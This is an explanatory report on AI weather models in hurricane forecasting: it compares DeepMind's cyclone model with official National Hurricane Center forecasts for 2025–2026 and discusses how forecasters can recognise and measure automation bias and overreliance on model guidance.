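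None of these aids used DeepMind's model in 2025. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026) reported in April that the model's results had prompted work to add it to the simple aids and HCCA. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated on 1 June 2026, lists the model as one of six members of TVCN and as a member of the simple intensity consensus, but does not list it as a member of HCCA.

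### DeepMind's cyclone model

Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* explains that DeepMind's FNV3 and WeatherNext Cyclones are the same model, and that GDMI is the Center's adjusted version of it. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the developers trained the model on global weather analyses and on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Its grid points are 28 kilometres apart, too far to show the narrow ring of strongest wind around a hurricane's eye, so the model learned from the storm records to predict a storm's maximum wind instead of taking it from its own wind map. DeepMind calls it an open research question why the forecasts are so accurate at this resolution.

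Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe how the model makes an ensemble. It produces different members through learned changes to the model itself, and training minimises the continuous ranked probability score at each location:

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

Here x and x′ are members picked at random and y is the observed value. Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach 80 or 120 knots. A two-member ensemble with one member predicting 80 and the other 120 scores 20 − 10 = 10 whichever happens. If both members predict 100, the score is 20 − 0 = 20, which is worse. Training on squared error would favour predicting 100 knots.

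### The track forecasts of 2025

The table shows average track errors in nautical miles from the Center's report. DeepMind's figures are for the adjusted average of its ensemble.

| Lead time (hours) | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
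| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. That understates the difference from 24 to 72 hours, when the model's errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller. The two were about equally accurate at 96 hours, and the official forecast was a little better at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was about as accurate as the model for the first 36 hours, but the model was better from 48 to 120 hours, with errors 27 percent smaller at 96 hours.

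The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The forecasters seem to have been more accurate on the omitted cases, since their five-day error in the eastern Pacific was 100 nautical miles over the whole season, compared with 112 in the table. The model might have done better on those storms too. The five-day figures also come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

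The forecasters had a good year by their own past standards. Their Atlantic track errors were below the previous five-year average at every lead time, and in the eastern Pacific they set accuracy records from one to five days ahead. At three days they beat HCCA by 7 percent in the Atlantic and 8 percent in the eastern Pacific. But they did 22 percent worse than DeepMind's model at three days in the Atlantic.

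That baseline is harsh for 2025, because nobody could have known in June that a model in its first season would beat the established consensus aids. It is fairer for 2026, when forecasters had a season of results to use.

### Does the official forecast beat every model?

In his interview with the National Weather Service, Hogsett said that the official forecast was the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The Center makes a similar claim about average errors in its list of models. Its tables for 2025 track forecasts contradict both statements. The contradiction remains even if DeepMind's entry is called an ensemble, because Cangialosi and colleagues count it among the individual models.

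The claim does fit the longer record. From 2023 to 2025, the best individual model for Atlantic tracks was ECMWF's physics-based one, with about 5 percent less skill than the official forecasts. DeepMind's model has no three-year record to compare. One season is also a short trial, and Cangialosi points out in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do* that the best model often changes from one season to the next.

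Cangialosi claims more narrowly in the slides that the Center provides the best guidance when accuracy and consistency are considered together. The verification report supports this for four- and five-day forecasts from 2023 to 2025. In the Atlantic, official forecasts had lower errors than HCCA and the main US, European and UK physics-based models, and changed less from one cycle to the next. They were about as accurate as the simple track consensus, and steadier. DeepMind's model was not in that comparison either, so the report does not show whether forecasters' greater steadiness makes up for their larger errors.

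### Intensity, and storms that strengthen rapidly

Forecasters did better on intensity, which the Center measures by the storm's strongest sustained wind. The table gives the average errors for 2025 in knots (one knot is 1.15 miles an hour).

| Lead time (hours) | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
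| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

In the Center's Atlantic table, DeepMind's model beat the official intensity forecasts at only three of the eight lead times, from 36 to 60 hours, and by less than a knot each time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were more accurate at all eight. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), however, reports that the model beat the official intensity forecasts at most lead times.

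The hardest cases are episodes of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, about a tenth of all forecasts there. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the real-time guidance did and had a higher critical success index (also called the threat score).

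The three-year comparisons in the report cover physics-based models, statistical models and consensus aids, but not DeepMind's model. The report compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, so DeepMind's model, which arrived in 2025, could not have qualified. Forecasters beat the older guidance, but these comparisons don't show whether they beat DeepMind's model. The test also covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it doesn't count false alarms for other storms.

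*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) includes both DeepMind's model and the official forecasts in its comparison for 2025. For rapid intensification in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the average wind error was 20.1 knots for the official forecasts and 23.8 for DeepMind's. The forecasters were at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers used the model's latest run, which would not have been ready in time for the official forecast. But the sample has so few storms that the gap could be due to chance. Both forecasts underestimated the storms' winds by about 20 knots on average.

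In results from Mark DeMaria that Local 10 published, DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter lead times. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three ensembles on recent storms. DeepMind's newest method gave the best track forecast for 59 percent of the storms and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 7 percent, but the learned models still forecast winds that were too weak.

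Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm that struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, shows how a learned model can influence an official forecast. The GFS wrongly forecast that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica. Hogsett says that the learned models settled very early on Melissa's likely track and intensity. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), DeepMind's model gave forecasters the extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts days ahead. But Allen and colleagues found that every system they compared underpredicted Melissa's peak. Melissa is also the example people tend to choose, and Hogsett says physics-based models did better in other storms.

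### Correcting the European learned model

A learned model can forecast a hurricane's track very well but have no useful skill at forecasting its intensity. DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, found this pattern in four earlier learned models on storms from 2023. ECMWF's AIFS showed the same pattern in 2025. Its track errors over the Atlantic and Pacific were lower than those of the official forecast, but its intensity forecasts were no better than those of a simple statistical baseline that uses no information about the current atmosphere.

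The average AIFS wind error was 28.9 knots across 70 storms worldwide, and the average bias was −28.8 knots, so almost all of the error came from making storms too weak. The model's grid is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core, and training smoothed the core further. Adding 29 knots to every forecast would not solve the problem, because the forecasts were too low by an average of 11 knots in the North Indian Ocean, 40 in the North Atlantic, and 71 during rapid intensification.

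In August 2026, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, announced a better solution, the AIFS-TC system that Allen and colleagues describe. It leaves AIFS unchanged and predicts the error in each of its intensity forecasts:

corrected wind = AIFS wind + 0.6 × a + 0.4 × b

The first correction, a, comes from decision trees that use 112 quantities, most of them calculated from the AIFS forecast. The second, b, comes from a neural network that also uses the predicted winds, temperature and humidity around the storm. Claude Fable 5, a large language model, designed and built the system in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

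The developers trained the correction on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025. The average error fell to 10.8 knots and the bias to −1.9. DeepMind's model had an error of 10.2 knots on the same storms, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Where official forecasts existed, their error was 10.7 knots and the corrected model's was 11.0.

These results are for past storms, and in August ECMWF was still preparing to run the correction in real time. It had trained the correction only on the single AIFS forecast, not the ensemble. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) advised readers to stay wary of weak hurricanes in the AIFS ensemble for the rest of the season, though forecasters could still use its tracks.

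### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

By 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones by as much as 30 percent at five days. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. They probably reflect mostly Pacific storms, because the Atlantic had not yet had a hurricane and the Pacific was on pace for a record number. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were more accurate than both.

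DeepMind published its paper on the model in *Nature* that August. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. That one-day gain is over other models, not the official forecast. The model's average track error at five days was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Franklin, Hogsett and Cangialosi are among the paper's co-authors, so the people who score the model also helped to evaluate it for DeepMind. But the Center itself produced the report that found the model more accurate than the Center's forecasters.

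The learned models had their most visible success of the year with Hurricane Isaias in October. The physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while the learned models forecast a stronger, faster one making landfall further east. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports an analysis by the company HurriLab. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the ECMWF and US physics-based ensembles put landfall at least a day too late and too far west. The analysis is not wholly independent, because Hogsett, who founded HurriLab after leaving the Center, had led the introduction of learned models there.

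The Center's forecasters moved towards the learned models in steps. At 11 a.m. on 7 October, they shifted the official track east but kept it west of both DeepMind's model and HCCA. They also issued coastal watches for wind and storm surge, because some guidance showed a stronger and faster storm on the eastern side. Twelve hours later, they were still giving extra weight to DeepMind's model and HCCA, and had begun issuing warnings. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, at about 9.30 p.m. on 9 October.

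The Center put Isaias's winds at landfall at 105 miles an hour, which is Category 2. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, calls it a major storm, but a major hurricane is usually defined as Category 3 or higher. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that the official forecast predicted the storm's intensity better than DeepMind's model did.

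In mid-October, Franklin's preliminary figures still showed that the model's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The Center published its full verification for 2025 at the end of March 2026, so the final figures for 2026 may not appear until spring 2027.

### Why forecasters change the track gradually

When a model's track jumps, forecasters often move the official track only part of the way, then move it further if the next few runs confirm the change. Local 10 reports that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep the forecast steady.

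An invented example shows the trade-off. The official forecast puts a hurricane's landfall at a town, and new guidance suddenly moves it 100 miles east. In each cycle, the forecaster moves the official track half the remaining distance towards the latest guidance. The table gives the predicted landfall in miles east of the town.

| Forecast | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
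| Guidance, if the shift is real | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Official forecast | 50 | 75 | 88 | 94 |
| Guidance, if the shift is a false signal | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Official forecast | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 |

The gradual forecast is wrong by 23 miles on average whether the storm comes ashore 100 miles east or hits the town. The guidance is exactly right in the first case and wrong by 25 miles on average in the second. Moving gradually therefore adds 23 miles of average error when the shift is real and removes only 2 when it is false. The main benefit is that the official forecast never swings 100 miles and back within 12 hours.

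Swings in the official track matter because officials cannot easily reverse an evacuation. The National Hurricane Center issues watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds or storm surge are due, and warnings about 36 hours before. If a county sends its buses home when the track moves away, then needs them again 12 hours later, it has lost half a day, and residents who have heard two reversals may doubt the next instruction. But changing the forecast gradually can leave a newly threatened town with less time to prepare. During Isaias, forecasters reduced that risk by issuing watches that allowed for guidance showing a more easterly path while the official track was still further west.

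A learned model can be more accurate than the official forecast but less steady, as happened with Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026. Lowell's predicted track moved well to the east during the last three days before its closest approach. DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the official forecast or any other guidance, but its predictions for the time of closest approach jumped around before settling on the eastward trend. The official forecast moved east more smoothly, and Franklin judged that it had found the right track faster than the model, with steadier timing.

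Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much accuracy the Center loses by changing its forecasts gradually. The gap of 15 nautical miles at three days in the Atlantic in 2025 includes that loss, but also the effect of giving weight to less accurate models. The Center's 2026 forecast cone has a radius of 95 nautical miles at three days, chosen to contain two-thirds of recent official errors. An evacuation planner therefore has to allow for much more uncertainty than the gap between the two forecasts.

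The Center could also use software to smooth DeepMind's forecasts, by averaging the last two or three predictions for the same hour, and compare the result with the official forecast. If the smoothed forecast were as steady as the official one and still more accurate, steadiness would no longer be a reason to prefer the official track.

### What the specialists add

The figures strongly support a smaller human role in forecasting tracks two to five days ahead. Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10, sees learned models beginning to outperform both human forecasters and physics-based models. But he told Meszaros that he was not worried about AI replacing people, and he expects human forecasters to keep finding model biases, spotting sudden changes in a storm and explaining the forecast.

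Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told Agence France-Presse that the specialist "becomes more important than ever". He argued that an algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, and that specialists must decide which models to blend when individual models' forecasts change wildly from cycle to cycle.

Brown's point about live data is most convincing for intensity forecasts for the next day, and the 2025 tables are consistent with it. At 12 hours, the official wind errors were about a knot smaller than DeepMind's in both basins. Observations of the storm's core are much less useful for predicting where the steering winds will take it in four days. The argument about blending is weaker, since HCCA also combines models automatically. Forecasters beat HCCA on most track forecasts in 2025, but they could use DeepMind's model and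 HCCA could not, so some of their advantage may have come from that model.

For the same reason, the official forecast was not purely human. The Center began using learned models in operations in late June 2025, and its official errors might have been larger without them. DeepMind's model also depends on people. It was trained on storm records that experts compiled after the storms, and the Center's software adjusts each run to match specialists' estimates of the storm's current position and strength. To measure what the forecasters and the model each contribute, forecasters would have to record a track before looking at DeepMind's model and then save their final version.

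DeepMind's model has only a sixth of the weight in the simple consensus, TVCN, when all six members are available, so following the consensus does not bring a forecaster very close to DeepMind's track. The model's record now justifies more weight than that from two to five days ahead, especially in the Pacific, and forecasters leaned towards it during Isaias. They have less reason to copy it outright, because even its short record covers a system that has changed. In September 2025 DeepMind updated the software that locates storms in the model's forecasts, and for 2026 it expanded the ensemble from 50 members to as many as 1,000.

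## Recognising when forecasters have relied on models too much

In 2025, the National Hurricane Center's Atlantic track forecasts for the first three days would have been more accurate on average if forecasters had copied DeepMind's model. Following a model closely is therefore not a mistake in itself, even when the forecast turns out to be wrong. Forecasters have relied on a model too much only if other evidence available before the deadline should have changed their forecast. Reviewers find this hard to judge fairly because they already know which evidence turned out to matter.

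### How automation bias arises

Checking a model takes time and attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed automation bias to how people divide limited attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under mental load. Forecasters' load is heaviest when dangerous weather is on the way, so they may skip checks when those checks matter most.

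A model's good record also makes checking its guidance seem pointless. Suppose observations would reveal an error in the guidance for one in every 50 forecasts, and each check takes ten minutes. A forecaster who catches every such error will still spend more than eight hours on checks for each one found. Brandon Locklear, a forecaster at the National Weather Service office in Raleigh, North Carolina, said that by January 2000 meteorologists had become overconfident that the models would predict any major storm (NC State's *Raleigh's Record Snow Surprised Everyone in January 2000*).

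A model's map of predicted rain looks equally complete everywhere, whereas a forecaster's own sketch of the weather has obvious gaps. The map has a value at every point, including places where the starting analysis was based on very few observations.

NASA's *Second Guessing Mother Nature*, an article about a snowstorm in 2000, explains that forecasters were reluctant to contradict the models in public because following the mainstream was safer for their reputations. A forecaster who misses a storm has an excuse if every model missed it too, but one whose warning closes the schools when no model predicted snow has no excuse if the snow doesn't come.

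### What experiments have found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Weather forecasters who edit a grid already filled with guidance are in a similar position, since accepting the guidance takes no work but changing it does.

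*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots who had to choose an airport for a diverted flight. In one scenario, both the AI system and the airline's preference favoured Hanover, and the researchers counted it as overreliance if a pilot chose Hanover without considering the traffic situation. One of eight pilots did so without AI, compared with six of eight who received a recommendation. With two other versions of the system, the figures were four and three out of eight. The increase with the recommendation was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.02), but the groups were so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.92 to 39. In another scenario, the AI favoured Casablanca and most pilots chose it, but their agreement is weak evidence that they relied on the AI, because almost all the pilots without AI chose Casablanca too.

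These results may exaggerate the problem among professionals. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work that matched their jobs, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent.

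The evidence on weather forecasters is less direct and mixed. Jones and Joslyn's Navy forecasters made the same checks even when they rated the models as poor, but Flora and colleagues' participants opened more maps when they had a learned product. Neither study measured how many forecasters noticed deliberately wrong guidance. The Hazardous Weather Testbed would be a good place to test this, since Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues studied forecasters' use of automated probabilities there in 2015 (*Forecaster decision-making with automated probabilistic guidance*, 2016).

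### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Average accuracy can hide both errors. In an invented example, guidance gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to issue a warning in 100 cases and is right in 80. Forecaster A accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The table compares A with two colleagues.

| Forecaster | Right guidance accepted (of 80) | Wrong guidance accepted (of 20) | Final decisions right (of 100) |
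|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 16 | 80 |
| B, who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| C, who is very suspicious | 60 | 0 | 80 |

All three forecasters are right as often as the guidance. Forecaster A corrected four wrong answers but spoiled four right ones, for no net gain. Forecaster C caught every error but also made 20 needless changes. A supervisor who saw only the last column could not tell that A and B need help spotting errors, while C needs to leave good guidance alone.

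A's 16 accepted errors may not all be due to overreliance, because A might have made some of them without guidance. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes a measure by Schemmer and colleagues that separately scores people's reliance on the AI and on themselves. To use a similar measure, a weather service would ask forecasters to write down their own answer before they see the guidance.

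Suppose A's first answer disagreed with the guidance in 34 cases. The guidance was right in 24 of them, and A switched to it in 20. A was right in the other 10, but kept that answer in only 4. The 6 correct answers that A gave up are the best candidates for overreliance. In the other 10 cases where A accepted wrong guidance, A had already made the same mistake independently.

Even those six decisions may have been reasonable. The guidance was right in 24 of the 34 disagreements, so a forecaster with no further evidence should usually side with it. Ten cases are also too few for a precise estimate. If A keeps the right answer in four of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 69 percent.

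### The snowstorm of January 2000

On the evening of Monday 24 January 2000, the forecast for Raleigh was 1–3 inches of snow. The Raleigh office kept raising its forecast as the snow fell, from 3–6 inches at 11 p.m. to 8–15 inches by 4.45 a.m. The airport received 20.3 inches, a record for a city that averaged six inches a year. At six that evening, television forecasters in Washington had predicted flurries and up to an inch, and the city got about 14 inches.

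Since the morning, radar had shown thunderstorms along the Gulf Coast that the models had mostly missed. Condensation in those storms released heat, which helped to strengthen a low off the coast and pull moisture much further inland than the models predicted. The Raleigh forecasters noticed the thunderstorms but did not immediately see what they meant for the snow. Model runs from Wednesday to Saturday had also indicated a possible major storm before the models dropped it. *NCEP short-range model guidance* (Manikin and Rogers, 2001) reports that forecasts from the Eta, one of the main US models, then improved with every run, but the Eta did not predict a major Mid-Atlantic snowfall until the last run before the heavy snow began.

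The Raleigh office's own review, the National Weather Service's *January 25, 2000 Winter Storm* (2000), stressed human analysis and said forecasters must compare models with observations well upstream as well as locally. In WRAL's *Fishel recalls forecasting record 2000 snowfall*, Fishel, a local television forecaster, blamed too much reliance on computer models.

That is only partly fair. Gary Lackmann, a meteorology professor at NC State University, saw the same thunderstorms on the maps that morning and thought they might add a few inches. He told NC State that nobody with the tools of the time would have predicted more than 20 inches. He and Michael Brennan, then a student and now director of the National Hurricane Center, took several years to work out fully how the thunderstorms had affected the snow. *Mesoscale predictability of the "surprise" snowstorm of 24-25 January 2000* found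 that a model with a finer grid could have forecast the storm well from ordinary data. So the observations contained the necessary information, but a model could extract far more from them than a person could in a few hours.

The missing thunderstorms gave forecasters good reason to doubt the forecast of 1 to 3 inches and to tell the public that much more snow was possible, though not enough reason to forecast 20 inches. Forecasters were too confident of a small snowfall because they relied on the models too much, but relying on them less would probably not have produced an accurate snow total.

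### New York in January 2015

Fifteen years later, forecasters made the opposite error in New York. They warned of a "potentially historic" snowstorm, according to Otto's *Mid-Atlantic to Northeast Major Winter Storm*, the Weather Prediction Center's review. The city closed its subway ahead of a snowstorm for the first time, but the storm passed 50 to 100 miles further east than expected. Central Park got about 8 inches on 27 January. Islip, about 50 miles away, had more than 20.

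The contrary evidence came mostly from other models. Andrea Thompson's *What Can We Learn from the NYC Forecast 'Bust'?* (2015) reports that the GFS and the Canadian model predicted a track further east, with much less snow for the city. Forecasters seemed to favour ECMWF's model, which was well known for its early forecast of Hurricane Sandy's path in 2012. They had less experience with the new version of the GFS, which the Weather Service had introduced on 14 January. "Everyone went with the Euro and it was wrong," said the private forecaster Rob Carolan, quoted in Insurance Journal (2015).

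But ECMWF's model and the NAM both predicted heavy snow. ECMWF reports in its own review that its ensemble's chance of roughly a foot of snow in New York fell from 80 percent to 60 and then 40 in successive forecasts, while the signal for Boston strengthened. A forecaster who looked only at ECMWF's single forecast would have missed this change.

Louis Uccellini, the Weather Service's director, said the agency had not done enough to communicate the uncertainty, and promised a review (MPR News' *Your local meteorologist* (2015)). He had made a similar point about the storm of 2000. The meteorologist Cliff Mass (2015) argued that forecasters were also too slow to change the New York forecast once the storm was clearly moving further offshore.

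Mass's criticism of the timing is the best argument that forecasters relied on models too much here. But a 40 percent chance of a foot of snow was still enough to justify many precautions, and Saslo, Grumm and Greybush (2017), in *Assessing the Ensemble Predictability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found that the limits of predictability justified the ensembles' wide spread. The available evidence supported a wider range and less confidence than a firm forecast of 8 inches. Forecasters had trusted one good model more than its own ensemble warranted. A rule to trust models less would not have helped them, since the GFS was the main model that had the storm right.

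### Hurricane Otis in October 2023

Hurricane Otis hit the Acapulco area of Mexico at 06.25 UTC on 25 October 2023 with Category 5 winds of 145 knots. The National Hurricane Center's season summary lists 52 direct deaths. The table shows the Center's forecasts over the final day before landfall, taken from *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 7* (2023) and the four discussions after it.

| Hours before landfall | Estimated wind at the time (knots) | Highest wind forecast (knots) | What forecasters said about the guidance |
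|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 45 | 60 | On the high side of it |
| 21 | 55 | 75 | At the high end of it |
| 15 | 60 | 80 | Above most of it |
| 9 | 110 | 120 | Above it |
| 6 | 125 | 140 | Not mentioned |

Forecasters saw evidence against the models' predictions for Otis. About 27 hours before landfall, satellite microwave data showed a ring in the storm's low-level structure, a possible sign of rapid intensification. The forecaster wrote that none of the models predicted rapid intensification, apparently because of wind shear and dry air, but kept the forecast on the high side of the guidance. Six hours later, a statistical index gave about a one in four chance of rapid intensification in the next 24 hours (National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 8* (2023)).

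Even a forecaster who had treated that chance as a certainty could have forecast far too weak a storm. A gain of 30 knots, the threshold for rapid intensification, would have taken Otis from 55 to 85 knots, but it gained 90 knots. Satellite estimates also lagged behind the storm's actual strength, which forecasters learned only when an aircraft measured winds of about 110 knots that afternoon (National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10* (2023)). The Eyewall's *Trying to make sense of why Otis exploded en route to Acapulco* calls the models' performance a catastrophic failure, but finds that the hints available on Tuesday morning would not have improved the official forecast much.

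Otis is therefore a poor example of overreliance. Forecasters departed from the models in the right direction, though not by nearly enough. They could have done more to publicise the risk. They gave the one in four chance in the technical discussion, but in the key messages below it they wrote that Otis would become a hurricane and did not mention rapid strengthening. In Axios' *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023), Brennan said that people had expected a hurricane, but that a Category 4 or 5 storm has very different effects.

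### Do learned models change the risk?

Learned models can make an error harder to see. When Storm Ciarán struck north-west Europe in November 2023, four of them predicted its track and central pressure well but missed the rapid increase in its winds (*Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023)). A forecaster who checked only the position and depth of the low would have found nothing wrong. The error was easier to see in January 2000, when the models then in use had no rain where the radar showed thunderstorms.

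Learned models can underestimate a storm's intensity, and so can the data they train on. *Kunyu* (2023) reports that Hurricane Otis is far too weak even in ERA5, the reanalysis on which many learned models train. Several models trained on such data may then agree on a storm that is too weak. DeMaria and colleagues found that the intensity forecasts of four early learned models differed from one another much less than those of four established models, but were much less accurate. Forecasters who treated that agreement as a reason for confidence would have been badly misled.

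Newer learned models are better at predicting storm intensity, but forecasters cannot assume that their errors always make storms too weak. In one of the forecasts that Allen and colleagues examined, DeepMind's model made Typhoon Fung-Wong about 25 knots too strong.

Following a model is more often the right choice when it has a strong recent record, but that record may also lead forecasters to stop looking for errors. Suppose an older model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and forecasters catch half of those errors, leaving 10 in the official forecasts. A better model is wrong in only 10 cases, but forecasters have come to trust it and catch just one error, leaving nine, only one fewer than before.

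The best-known storms of 2025 and 2026 are not clear cases of overreliance on learned models. Forecasters would have predicted Hurricane Isaias's track better if they had followed the learned models sooner. Every system underpredicted Hurricane Melissa's peak, so consulting another model would not have corrected the forecast. In the February 2026 blizzard, many forecasters doubted a physics-based model that was right. In a convincing case, a forecaster would have followed a learned model while observations contradicted it.

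### What a supervisor can check

A supervisor can look for signs of overreliance in ordinary forecasts, without waiting for a disaster. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Discussions cite only models, never observations | The forecast is for six days ahead, when current observations say little |
| Forecasts never depart from the guidance | Past edits to this kind of forecast made it worse |
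| The forecast follows every new model run | New observations have improved the later runs |
| Forecasters make fewer changes on busy shifts | They are concentrating on the places most at risk |

The Otis discussions contrast usefully with the first sign. In them, the forecaster names the worrying observation, explains why the models might not respond to it and states how far the official forecast differs from the models' predictions. A supervisor can assess that reasoning whether or not the forecast succeeds.

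Software could also flag every case in which an observation available before the forecast deadline differs from the model guidance by at least a set amount, for example when radar shows heavy rain where the model has none. The flags use only information forecasters had access to at the time, so hindsight cannot affect which cases the supervisor examines. If forecasters changed the forecast in 24 of 30 flagged cases on quiet shifts but only 9 of 30 on busy ones, workload would be the likely problem. The supervisor would still need to check whether the changes improved the forecasts.

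After a failure, the service could show the evidence available at the time to forecasters who don't know the outcome, mixed with evidence from similar days when the models were right. If these forecasters depart from the models just as often on the days when the models were right, the evidence was not a usable warning.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a more direct test, in which an organisation plants mistakes in AI output and checks whether staff notice. The paper outlines an experiment to find out whether such drills reduce overreliance, but reports no results. A weather service could run a drill on replayed storms, where a missed error would endanger nobody. It might remove an area of rain from the model's map but leave it on the radar, much as happened in January 2000. Some replays should contain no planted error, because otherwise a forecaster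 who rejected all guidance would get a perfect score.

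## Moving forecasters' time from editing maps to advising decision makers

Forecasters in US offices have long spent a large part of their shifts adjusting maps, which leaves less time to check the guidance or explain it. UCAR's *Introduction to the NWS National Blend of Global Models*, a training lesson with examples from 2015, puts the time at up to four hours on some shifts. The National Weather Service now leaves more of this work to software and wants forecasters to spend more time on decision support, which means advising emergency managers and other officials.

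### What editing the grids involves

Each of the Weather Service's 122 local offices produces forecast grids for its own area. Each grid holds the forecast of one element, such as temperature or wind, at points a few kilometres apart. Software joins the offices' grids into a national forecast.

The National Weather Service's *Forecast Process* explains that forecasters usually start with the current forecast grid or load a model they prefer, then raise, lower or redraw the values over part of the map. Suppose a forecaster expects cold air to collect in a valley tonight and thinks the minimum temperature on the map is three degrees too high. The forecaster outlines the valley and lowers the minimum. One tool then recalculates the hourly temperatures, another keeps the dew points from exceeding them, and a third calculates the relative humidity. The forecaster compares the grids with those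 of neighbouring offices, settles any differences by instant message, and then runs the programs that write the public forecasts.

National Weather Service instructions tell offices to add a new seventh day to their forecast grids at least once a day, and to update the grids whenever they no longer match the expected weather. For years, forecasters in each office also chose their own models and tools. The National Weather Service's *Operations and Workforce Analysis Catalog* (2017), which reports a review the agency began with the consultancy McKinsey in 2015, found that these separate choices duplicated work and made forecasts inconsistent. One office manager complained that forecasters wasted time because neighbouring offices kept making meaningless changes, especially to forecasts several days ahead.

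### How software came to supply the first draft

The National Blend of Models grew out of forecasters' attempts to save time. *An Historical Overview of NOAA's National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Rudack, 2020) traces much of the early work to the office near Milwaukee. The Weather Service's Central Region set up a team in 2008 to spread these methods, and by 2012 the region's forecast scores had noticeably improved. After Hurricane Sandy, a 2013 disaster relief law provided money for a national version. The first version began running on 6 January 2016, using three global models and two sets of statistical guidance. By the time Rudack wrote, the Blend had almost 30 inputs and ran every hour.

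For temperature, the software corrects each model's forecast for its recent errors, then averages the corrected forecasts, giving more weight to the models that have been more accurate. Suppose one model predicts 31°C but has recently been two degrees too warm, and another predicts 25°C but has been one degree too cold. The corrected forecasts are 29°C and 26°C. If the first model has been accurate enough to get two-thirds of the weight, the blended forecast is 28°C. For elements such as visibility, whose errors do not suit this kind of correction, the developers set the weights in advance from tests on past forecasts.

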